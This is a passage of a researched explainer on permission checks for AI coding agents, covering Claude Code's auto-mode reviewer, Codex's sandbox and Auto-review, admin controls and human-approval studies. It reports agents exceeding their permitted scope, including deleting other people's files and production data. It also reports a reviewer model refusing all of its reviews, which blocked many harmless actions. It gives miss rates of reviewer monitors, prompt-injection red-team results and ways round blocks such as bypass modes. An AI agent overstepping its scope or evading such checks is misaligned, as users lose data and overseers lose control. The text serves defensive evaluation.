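Anthropic's 10,000 actions came from everyday work, where most commands are clearly harmless. Two independent groups tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim is clear but its limits are not. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 such requests, such as to cancel jobs or delete old branches, and defined which targets the agent was allowed to change in each. They then checked 253 actions that changed something.

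Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets, partly because 36.8% of all actions were file edits inside the project, which bypass the reviewer. Claude Code exempts these edits because a developer can undo them, but if a project file holds the records of a running system, editing it can have the same effect as a command. Of the 160 actions that did reach the reviewer, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks.

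In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests on Claude Code 2.1.311 and reported the results in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The reviewer missed 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope (54%), too small a sample to show an improvement since April. It blocked the other 11 (46%), but it also blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions (37%), and the difference between those two blocking rates could be due to chance. The reviewers in two other products missed a larger share of the actions outside the permitted scope, 93% in Codex 0.164.0 and 80% in Qwen Code 0.26.1, a coding agent from Alibaba.

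Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments, and the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, a limit the request did not mention. It is therefore fair to object that the reviewers' accuracy was judged against rules they had no way of knowing. But Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat anything the user has not authorised as unauthorised, and by that standard it should have blocked the deletion of somebody else's files.

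Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as the owner and the project, and submitted the same actions to the reviewers again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false positive rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the extra sentence, none of them attempted an action outside the scope. A developer can get much of this benefit by writing "delete only my own branches" instead of "clean up the branches". However, the sentences in the experiment were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, and a user's own sentence might leave something out.

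A stronger reviewer model did not solve the problem. Replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 cut Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because Opus refused all 197 second-stage reviews. Claude Code blocks an action when its review fails, so every refusal counted as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

The experiment is also relevant to Anthropic's decision to hide tool output from the reviewer. Yang and colleagues had nine models follow the same review procedure with and without that output. Under the vague requests, the output made little difference (misses went from 58% to 62%), which fits Anthropic's own finding. When the request stated the scope, the output reduced misses from 9% to 2%. The effect was largest when agents cancelled jobs by identification number, where misses fell from 60% to 4%, because a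 reviewer that sees only the number cannot check whose job it is. Hiding the output therefore increases misses mainly when users state the scope. Anthropic hides it to protect the reviewer from hostile text, which none of these tests included.

The reviewer's verdicts also vary between runs. Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's reviewer three times under the original requests, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

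### Deliberate attacks: Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Some were attempts to leak data, and others covered safety-related threats or a broad range of failures. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of the successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public.

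Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is more informative because Anthropic could have tuned the reviewer to the attacks it was shown. Anthropic does not say how many attacks there were, so outsiders can't calculate the margin of error.

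Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The ordinary rate could still be higher than 7%. In March, the reviewer missed a larger share of the overeager actions than of the synthetic data leaks. An openly malicious command may be easier to recognise than a helpful one that goes too far.

Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile text reaching the agent through a tool or a web page. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or stolen data. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. The test covered the versions available on 17 July 2026.

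| Product | Permission mode | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.205 | Auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code 2.1.205 | Bypass mode | Average of Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% |
| Codex 0.144.5 | Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex 0.144.5 | Full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The second row matters most for judging the reviewer. With almost all checks off, Anthropic's models still resisted nearly every attack, so auto mode had very little to stop. The test is therefore weak evidence about the reviewer, though it is good evidence about the models. In Codex, attacks succeeded less than a third as often under Auto-review as under full access. The reviewer and the sandbox may both have contributed, because full access also turns off the sandbox, while OpenAI describes Auto-review as a change of reviewer that grants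 no new permissions.

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, which if anything should have made them more effective against Anthropic's models than OpenAI's. It used the same browser tools for both products and left out the companies' own browser safeguards. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figures may already have been out of date.

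With zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But the test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and runs of the same scenario are not really independent. Counting each scenario only once raises the upper limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and real attackers can keep trying new ones.

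Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the reviewer is better than having users constantly click to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that worked against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs. Rehberger cautioned that five runs are too few to give a general success rate, but they do show that a determined attacker can sometimes succeed.

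### Hard denies

Most of the reviewer's block rules don't apply if the user clearly asks for the action. In August 2026, Anthropic described a recently added, stricter category, the *hard deny*, for actions the reviewer is never supposed to approve. The built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets somewhere outside the user's trusted systems. Users and administrators can add others.

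The reviewer applies its rules in a fixed order. Hard denies come first, and neither an exception nor a request from the user can override them. Ordinary block rules, called soft denies, come next. A listed exception can override a soft deny, and so can a user message that specifically describes the action.

This order addresses the main error from March. A soft deny requires the reviewer to judge whether the user's words amount to consent, and it sometimes judges wrongly. Consent is irrelevant under a hard deny, so a loosely worded request cannot cause that error. The reviewer can still fail to recognise that a command would leak data.

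A hard deny applies only in auto mode, so it is not a hard stop. A developer who wants to publish a private file can run the command in another terminal or leave auto mode with a key press. In Manual mode, the program prompts for approval of that specific command. This is a reasonable way to allow an exception, since a person has to look at the command itself before approving it. If the developer switches to bypass mode instead, the command runs without a prompt.

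Users can also delete the built-in rule by accident. A custom list of hard denies replaces the default list unless it includes the entry `$defaults`. A developer who adds a rule about payment records but omits that entry has no protection against other leaks. Claude Code's set-up command includes the entry when it adds hard denies, and `claude auto-mode config` prints the rules in force. Still, it would be safer to keep the defaults unless the user explicitly removes them.

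Organisations have somewhat more control. A developer cannot remove hard denies that an administrator has put in managed settings, but can override the organisation's soft denies by adding a personal exception. Claude Code ignores reviewer rules in a project's own settings files, so a downloaded repository cannot add exceptions. Anthropic recommends a deny rule in managed settings for actions that must never run. A deny rule matches the text of a command, while a hard deny matches its meaning, so an organisation worried about leaks has good reason to use both.

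### OpenClaw's narrower reviewer

OpenClaw, the agent in the inbox incident, gives its reviewer much less authority. According to OpenClaw's *exec approvals*, the agent ran commands without approval prompts by default in May 2026. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduced an auto mode that users can turn on instead.

In this mode, a command on the user's allowlist runs at once. For any other command, the program sends the reviewer the command, the folder and machine where it would run, the names of the environment variables, and an analysis of the command's structure. The reviewer can allow that one execution if the risk is low, but it cannot approve future runs or make a final refusal. The decision goes to a person if the reviewer finds the command risky or unclear, if it does not answer in time, or if the command contains text meant to instruct the reviewer.

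The description does not include the conversation, so OpenClaw's reviewer cannot mistake a vague request for consent, as Anthropic's does. It also has no way to tell when the developer has consented. If the developer had explicitly asked for the forced push, Claude Code's reviewer could approve it, while OpenClaw's would probably still pass it to the developer. OpenClaw gives no error rates, but its design limits the damage from a mistaken approval to a single command.

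The drawback is more interruptions, and the design depends on somebody answering them. OpenClaw can send its prompts to chat services such as Telegram and Slack. Summer Yue, who could not stop her agent from her phone, might have received a prompt that way before the first bulk deletion, if her mail program was not on the allowlist. According to OpenClaw, if no one can be reached, the program uses a fallback set on the machine, which denies the command by default. Overnight, an agent in this mode would therefore complete the commands its reviewer considers low-risk and skip the rest, including harmless ones that a reviewer with access to the conversation could have approved.

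## OpenAI Codex: the sandbox, the reviewer and the administrator's limits

OpenClaw's reviewer has to check every command the user hasn't already allowed. Codex sends far fewer commands to a reviewer because it runs most of them in a sandbox without asking for approval. That sandbox is on by default, whereas users have to turn on Claude Code's, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Except where noted, the details of Codex here date from May and June 2026 and may have changed.

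### Two separate controls

Codex users choose a *sandbox mode*, which determines what a command can reach, and an *approval policy*, which determines when the agent must ask first.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes three sandbox modes. In `read-only`, commands can't change files. In `workspace-write`, they can change files in the working folder and temporary folders, but can't use the network unless the user turns it on. The third mode, `danger-full-access`, imposes no limits.

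Under the `on-request` approval policy, Codex prompts the user for approval when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox. Under `untrusted`, it prompts before running any command except known safe reads. Under `never`, it doesn't prompt. Users can also keep prompts for some kinds of request and have Codex reject the others automatically.

Without a sandbox, the approval policy is the only control on what the agent does. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* reports that Codex had no Windows sandbox in September 2025. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even file reads, or turn on full access.

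Suppose the developer with the folder of websites asks Codex to remove an old site and update another. The agent requests `rm -rf old-site` and then `npm install`, which downloads the packages a site depends on. The table shows what happens with the default network setting.

| Sandbox mode and approval policy | `rm -rf old-site` | `npm install` |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only`, `on-request` | Prompt | Prompt |
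| `read-only`, `never` | Fails | Fails |
| `workspace-write`, `untrusted` | Prompt | Prompt |
| `workspace-write`, `on-request` | Runs | Prompt |
| `workspace-write`, `on-request`, with Auto-review | Runs without review | Reviewer decides |
| `workspace-write`, `never` | Runs | Fails |
| Full access | Runs | Runs |

Codex recommends the fourth combination for folders under version control. The deletion then runs without a prompt, but the developer may be able to undo it. Codex keeps the project's `.git` folder, which stores its history, read-only even though the agent can write to the files around it. If the developer had committed `old-site` to git, the history would still contain it, but any photographs never committed would be gone. Because `.git` is read-only, commands that write to the history, such as `git commit`, have to run outside the sandbox and therefore need approval.

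For a folder without version control, Codex recommends `read-only`. This is a sensible default, since an agent's mistakes are harder to reverse there.

### Never asking, with and without a sandbox

With the sandbox on, `never` is stricter than `on-request` because nobody can grant an exception, even though its name suggests the most permissive policy. When `npm install` fails, the agent has to finish what it can without the new packages.

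This suits unattended runs. A nightly clean-up would not wait at a prompt, and its shell commands could not delete files outside its working folder. The developer should start it in a folder that holds only logs and build files, because it can still delete anything there.

The flag `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short, removes both controls. Trębacz and colleagues write that the environment then enforces no rules, although OpenAI trains the model to obey its policy. By that account, full access has no equivalent of Hermes Agent's fixed blocklist or Claude Code's deletion prompt, so a mistaken command to delete the home folder would run.

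By default, Codex searches the web using a stored index of pages that OpenAI maintains, which reduces the agent's exposure to prompt injection. In full access, it fetches live pages unless the user switches back to the index. Full access therefore makes the agent more likely to read hostile instructions and also removes the limits on what it can do in response.

The flag has a legitimate use. Codex's sandbox may not work inside some containers, so OpenAI suggests letting the container set the limits and running Codex with full access inside it, but only for trusted repositories. A malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login.

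### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 for users who found the prompts at the sandbox boundary too frequent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent still has to ask for approval in the same situations, but a second Codex agent answers instead of the developer. Users have to turn the feature on.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the main agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their output, and the exact request. It does not see the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to gather missing facts, but rarely does. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, it sees tool output, so it can check, for example, who owns a job the agent wants to cancel. An attacker's text may also reach it through that output.

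The reviewer also grades the risk of each action. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions if its policy allows them. A high-risk action needs sufficient authorisation from the user and must not match a deny rule in the policy. The policy denies critical-risk actions. Codex doesn't run the action if the review fails, returns an unreadable answer or takes too long, though it tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is dangerous.

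After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to use a workaround to reach the same outcome. It may try a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. Codex aborts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews of that turn. Claude Code's November rule is more lenient because it lets the agent keep working in a scripted run after reaching the limit.

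Auto-review does nothing when the approval policy is `never`, because the agent then makes no approval requests. A developer who selects both for an overnight job gets only the protection of the sandbox. Auto-review also has nothing to review under full access, where there is no boundary to cross. Requests to operate another application on the screen still go to the user, even when auto-review is active.

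### 200 times fewer interruptions

Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

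With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted somebody, so interruptions fell 240-fold in this example. The ratio depends on the work and on how the user has set up the sandbox. A developer who constantly installs packages would send more requests to the reviewer. OpenAI advises users with too many routine reviews to widen the sandbox slightly, for example by adding a scratch folder, or to allow a specific command such as `cargo test`. It warns against allowing every command that begins with `python` or `curl`.

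In a sample from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it. This figure measures convenience and would be just as high if some of the approved actions had been harmful. OpenAI compared the reviewer's answers with requests that users had approved, so most of the other 0.9% are requests that a user approved and the reviewer did not. Some of those users may have approved without looking closely.

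OpenAI measured safety separately, mostly with synthetic cases, because its everyday traffic contains few dangerous actions.

| Test | Dangerous cases denied | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection: running outside code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Prompt injection: all categories, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | 3.9% |

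The 99.3% catch rate in the main results excludes destructive deletions and data tampering. Including them raises the miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues write in a footnote that the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. If so, many of these were questionable test cases more than failures. Still, Jason Lemkin, Summer Yue and Jer Crane all suffered deletions, which the 99.3% figure doesn't cover.

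MonitoringBench is also easier to pass than the percentage suggests, because the reviewer is counted as successful if it would reject at least one action in a run. The result doesn't show whether that rejection would have come before the damage.

These results look much better than the 93% miss rate that Yang and colleagues found for Codex's reviewer, but their test used vague requests that left most limits unstated. OpenAI's synthetic cases covered recognisable dangers such as irreversible operations and weakened security. The reviewer is therefore probably better at spotting an obviously harmful upload than at working out which of several similar folders a request covered.

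The April version of the reviewer used GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at recognising what the user wanted, so newer reviewers may well have lower miss rates.

### Denials that a user cannot clear

A developer who disagrees with a denial can type `/approve` and select the action from a list of up to ten recent denials. This approves one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry. It sees that the user has approved the action but can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

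OpenAI's guide does not list those kinds, but the risk grades indicate which they are. Approval can clear the denial of a high-risk action by supplying authorisation that the action may have lacked. It cannot remove a matching deny rule or help with a critical-risk action, which the policy denies regardless of authorisation. For example, if the reviewer blocked an upload to the developer's new hosting provider because the address was unfamiliar, `/approve` would probably work. If the reviewer judged that the upload would expose customers' passwords, the block might stand.

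This resembles a hard deny in Claude Code's auto mode, and neither is a hard stop. On a personal laptop, developers can replace the reviewer's policy in a local configuration file, go back to approving requests themselves, or switch to full access, which removes the approval step. An administrator can block these options.

### Closing the ways out with requirements.toml

Administrators set Codex's requirements in a file called `requirements.toml`. To rule out full access, they list the sandbox modes that employees may use and leave that one off:

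`allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]`

If an employee then starts Codex with `--yolo`, the program falls back to a permitted setting and notifies the employee. Similar lines can rule out the `never` policy and make Auto-review the only permitted reviewer. An administrator can also set the organisation's part of the reviewer's policy, which takes precedence over anything the employee has written. With all of these in place, an employee cannot get a critical-risk action approved within Codex, but could still run the command in another terminal.

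The file can forbid particular commands or force a prompt for them, but it cannot allow any. When several rules match, the most restrictive one applies. One of OpenAI's examples forbids `rm` and recommends `git clean -fd` instead. That is an odd choice, because `git clean -fd` deletes untracked files, which git cannot restore.

Administrators can also block the agent from reading certain files, such as the folder of SSH keys. Such a rule could have hidden the access token from the agent at PocketOS, if someone had known which file held it. Codex needs the sandbox to enforce these rules, so it automatically disallows full access when any are set. On Windows without a Linux layer, the rules apply to Codex's own file tools but not to shell commands.

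Organisations can assign different requirements to different groups of employees. If someone belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the first matching set and does not fill any gaps in it from the second. An administrator who bans full access for contractors therefore has to check that no earlier group in the list includes any of them.

A more serious weakness affects requirements that Codex downloads from OpenAI's servers when an employee signs in. As of June 2026, if Codex had no valid saved copy and could not fetch a new one, it ran without those requirements instead of failing closed. An outage could therefore lift a rule that the employee is not supposed to be able to lift. OpenAI presumably did not want a network fault to stop a whole company from working. Codex also reads requirements from a file on the machine or from the company's device management system, so an administrator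 who needs a limit to hold during an outage can set it there too.

### How OpenAI limits its own staff

On 8 May, OpenAI (2026) published some of the settings it uses for its own employees. Auto-review is on, and by late April that mode accounted for most of the company's use of the Codex desktop app, measured by text processed. The table shows what the published settings allow and forbid.

| What an employee's agent tries to do | Result |
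|---|---|
| Change files under `~/development`, inside the sandbox | Runs |
| View pull requests on GitHub, or inspect a computing cluster | Runs outside the sandbox without approval |
| Contact OpenAI's sites or Microsoft's login page | Allowed |
| Contact an unfamiliar site | Needs approval |
| Contact `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text | Blocked |
| Search the web | Stored pages only |
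| Run with full access | Ruled out |

The settings let the agent do a lot inside the boundary. Many programmers keep all their projects in one folder like `~/development`, so an agent working on one project could delete another without a prompt or a review. OpenAI evidently accepts that risk in return for fewer interruptions, and it can probably restore most code from a shared server. The same setting would be too risky for a freelancer whose folder holds the only copies of clients' websites.

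The published settings also leave employees some choices. They rule out full access but do not mention the approval policy, so an employee could apparently still select `never` inside the sandbox. OpenAI turns on Auto-review in the ordinary configuration file rather than in the requirements, which suggests that employees can go back to approving requests themselves. The sandbox stays on in both cases, and OpenAI may have other, unpublished rules.

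The company makes employees sign in through its own ChatGPT workspace, which ties their use of Codex to the workspace's controls. It also logs prompts, approval decisions and blocked connections, which helps people understand incidents but doesn't prevent them. When security software on an employee's computer raises an alarm, an AI agent uses these logs to work out what the employee had asked for and passes its analysis to the security team.

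OpenAI also uses the Codex sandbox and Auto-review for agents that run continuously. In a post on securing agents like OpenClaw, it lists both alongside agent identity and monitoring.

### Fixed for the employee, adjustable for the employer

The ban on full access works like a hard stop for an OpenAI engineer, who can't lift it with any setting in Codex, but the company can change it by editing one line in a policy file. OpenAI says that a change to the cloud-managed file takes effect for the employees it covers as soon as the administrator saves it.

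The same is true of the reviewer's instructions. *Use workspace requirements for guardian prompt override*, a change to the Codex code, explains how OpenAI maintains its own version of them ("guardian" is the reviewer's name in the code). A Codex administrator can replace that text in the policy editor. The administrator could also give one group of employees different instructions, so the reviewer might approve a request from one engineer that it would refuse from a colleague. The employer's control has limits too, because the template around the instructions is built into the program.

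This arrangement has an advantage over both a hard stop and a personal setting. An engineer annoyed by a blocked command can't remove the rule, but the company can make an exception for a team with a good reason. But a single bad edit loosens the rule for everyone it covers, including people who didn't ask for more freedom and may not notice the change.

Two other coding agents give administrators a simpler switch. Tabnine, a maker of AI programming tools, describes in *YOLO Mode* the one it added to its command-line agent in version 6.4.0. It stops ordinary users from entering skip-approvals mode through a launch flag, the in-session menu or a scripted run. The switch is off by default, so every employee can use the mode until an administrator turns the switch on. Sessions already running keep their old settings until the user restarts them.

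Cline, another coding agent, has a setting called `yoloModeAllowed`. If an administrator sets it to `false`, the switch for YOLO mode stops working in every user's copy, immediately according to Cline's developer. If the setting is `true` or left out, each user decides whether to turn the mode on.

| | Codex | Tabnine | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the administrator does nothing | Full access is available | Skip-approvals mode is available | Skip-approvals mode is available |
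| What the administrator can restrict | Sandbox modes, approval policies, reviewers, commands, files and websites | Skip-approvals mode | Skip-approvals mode |
| What the restriction keeps in place | The sandbox, and prompts or reviews at its boundary | Approval prompts | Approval prompts |

All three companies leave the most permissive mode available by default, although Cline advises most organisations to turn it off. A small company with no dedicated administrator may never find the setting. Making the mode unavailable by default would suit small companies better, since organisations that want it will look for the setting.

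Cline suggests allowing the mode in isolated test environments, which is reasonable, but it also lists personal development machines as a possible exception. Those machines often hold passwords and tokens for live systems, so a mistake there can affect those systems too.

Tabnine's switch will soon matter less because the company has stopped developing the command-line agent and will deprecate it after 31 December 2026. It is moving users to a plugin for another agent, OpenCode. Administrators who rely on the restriction will need to check that the replacement has an equivalent.

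The last row of the table matters most. When an administrator rules out full access in Codex, the operating system still limits the agent's commands, even if the employee pays no attention. In Tabnine and Cline, the employee goes back to answering prompts, so the restriction helps only as much as the employee reads them.

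## Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers: how well people review prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how closely people read approval prompts. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

### One dangerous prompt per session

A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its article but as "paid developers" in a chart caption, so it is unclear how many write software for a living. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

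Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic gives no examples, but a request to delete the home folder in the middle of routine test runs would fit the description.

With this many testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

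Anthropic does not say how many testers saw the command late, or whether its position was random. People who approve quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may have contained more of them. Habit is still the most likely explanation for most of the fall. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes supporting evidence from research on browser warnings and security dialogues, which shows that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

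The study doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused, which would help in judging both results. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Blocking too much is unlikely to explain auto mode's result, since Anthropic had measured a false positive rate of 0.4% in March, though on an earlier version.

### What a person adds to the reviewer model

A tester and auto mode both judged each command, so their decisions can be compared one by one. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The number of commands that both allowed and the number that both blocked can be calculated by subtracting these figures from the totals.

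| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the reviewer model for every command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the model alone. The catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%, and 110 dangerous commands would still have run. To stop those six additional commands, the person would have had to answer a prompt for every harmless command in those sessions.

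Two checks catch the most together when they make different mistakes. The testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. They refused six, which is too few to be due to chance. The commands that auto mode allowed were apparently harder for people to catch too, perhaps because they looked less alarming.

The calculation assumes that the person reviews everything, as the testers did. Someone who saw only a few doubtful commands forwarded by the model might do better, but the table can't show how much better.

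### Approvals and settings in everyday use

By August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic calls it *approval fatigue* when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. But a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because nearly all of an agent's requests are harmless and an attentive person would approve those too.

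Anthropic also cites as evidence that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This is at most suggestive, because people reject a plan when they want a different design, which is rarely a reason to reject a request to run the tests. Users reject 3% of permission prompts, and this is a more useful baseline for the experiment. After 50 prompts, testers refused a clearly dangerous command about 5% of the time, hardly more often than users refuse prompts of any kind.

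Reviewing plans may still be worth a person's attention. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when the supervision centred on a plan, but people in those groups did not improve as much at correcting a problematic action once it was visible.

Many users loosen their settings to get fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written an allow rule for shell commands, nearly always a broad rule of the kind that auto mode suspends. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

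An outside count gives a similar picture. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub.

| What the settings file contains | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Permission for any `rm` command | 22.2% |
| Permission for any `git push` | 19.7% |
| Permission for any Python command | 14.5% |
| At least one deny rule | 1.1% |

Developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, so the sample may overrepresent careless developers. Claude Code itself also contributes to broad permissions. When a user keeps approving similar commands, it offers to add a rule, and UpGuard found that the proposed rule can cover a command with any arguments.

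Experienced users are even less likely to require approvals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. That can work when an agent drifts towards a bad design over twenty minutes, but it would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

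*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weak review by the user contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run automatically. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files (a few reports fall into both groups). A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, so reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped. The reports can't show how often prompts prevented damage, because people don't report deletions they refused.

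### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

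Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. Anyone who follows that advice will do their riskiest work in Manual mode, and mistakes in that work are more likely to reach level 7. The gap could therefore appear even if manual review were safer for any given task.

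The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged. For example, ten out of 10,000 sessions in each mode might have done serious unrequested harm. If the system flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally harmful. Anthropic does not give the real numbers. The experiment with the testers is much stronger evidence because the person and the model judged the same commands.

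### Whether people take more care with their own code

The testers had nothing of their own in the test environment, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do harm. People are probably more careful with their own files, but surveys of working developers give little reason to expect a large difference.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. It seems that people can review an agent's code carefully and still approve the commands it runs without close review.

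The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the others for six of the seven kinds of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long the developers had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line records of code changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

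In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. Just under half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the last figure is an underestimate. One interviewee said that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

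But 76.6% also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If people did this reliably, far more than 13.6% of the testers should have refused a clearly dangerous command. Either the study made them unusually careless or people overestimate their own vigilance. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that overestimation is at least part of the explanation.

The testers also lacked the knowledge a developer has of their own project, such as whether `old-site` has a backup. That knowledge matters a good deal for vague requests, but less for commands that are obviously dangerous. Auto mode's reviewer also handled vague requests poorly in Yang and colleagues' test. A developer who knows what they meant by "clean up the branches" might judge such requests better than the reviewer, so the 89% figure should not be applied to them.

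### Experiments in which people refused more

Two other experiments from 2026 found much higher refusal rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet or reading recent bank transactions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers received 12 requests each, half of which broke a limit the user had set.

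| Study and type of prompt | Bad requests per person | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1, among routine prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequences explained | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

Much of the difference is probably due to how often bad requests appeared. Someone who refused a request a minute ago has a reason to read the next one, whereas Anthropic's testers might have approved fifty harmless commands before the dangerous one arrived. Participants in the other two experiments also only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers had coding to do. Real work with an agent is more like Anthropic's set-up in both respects.

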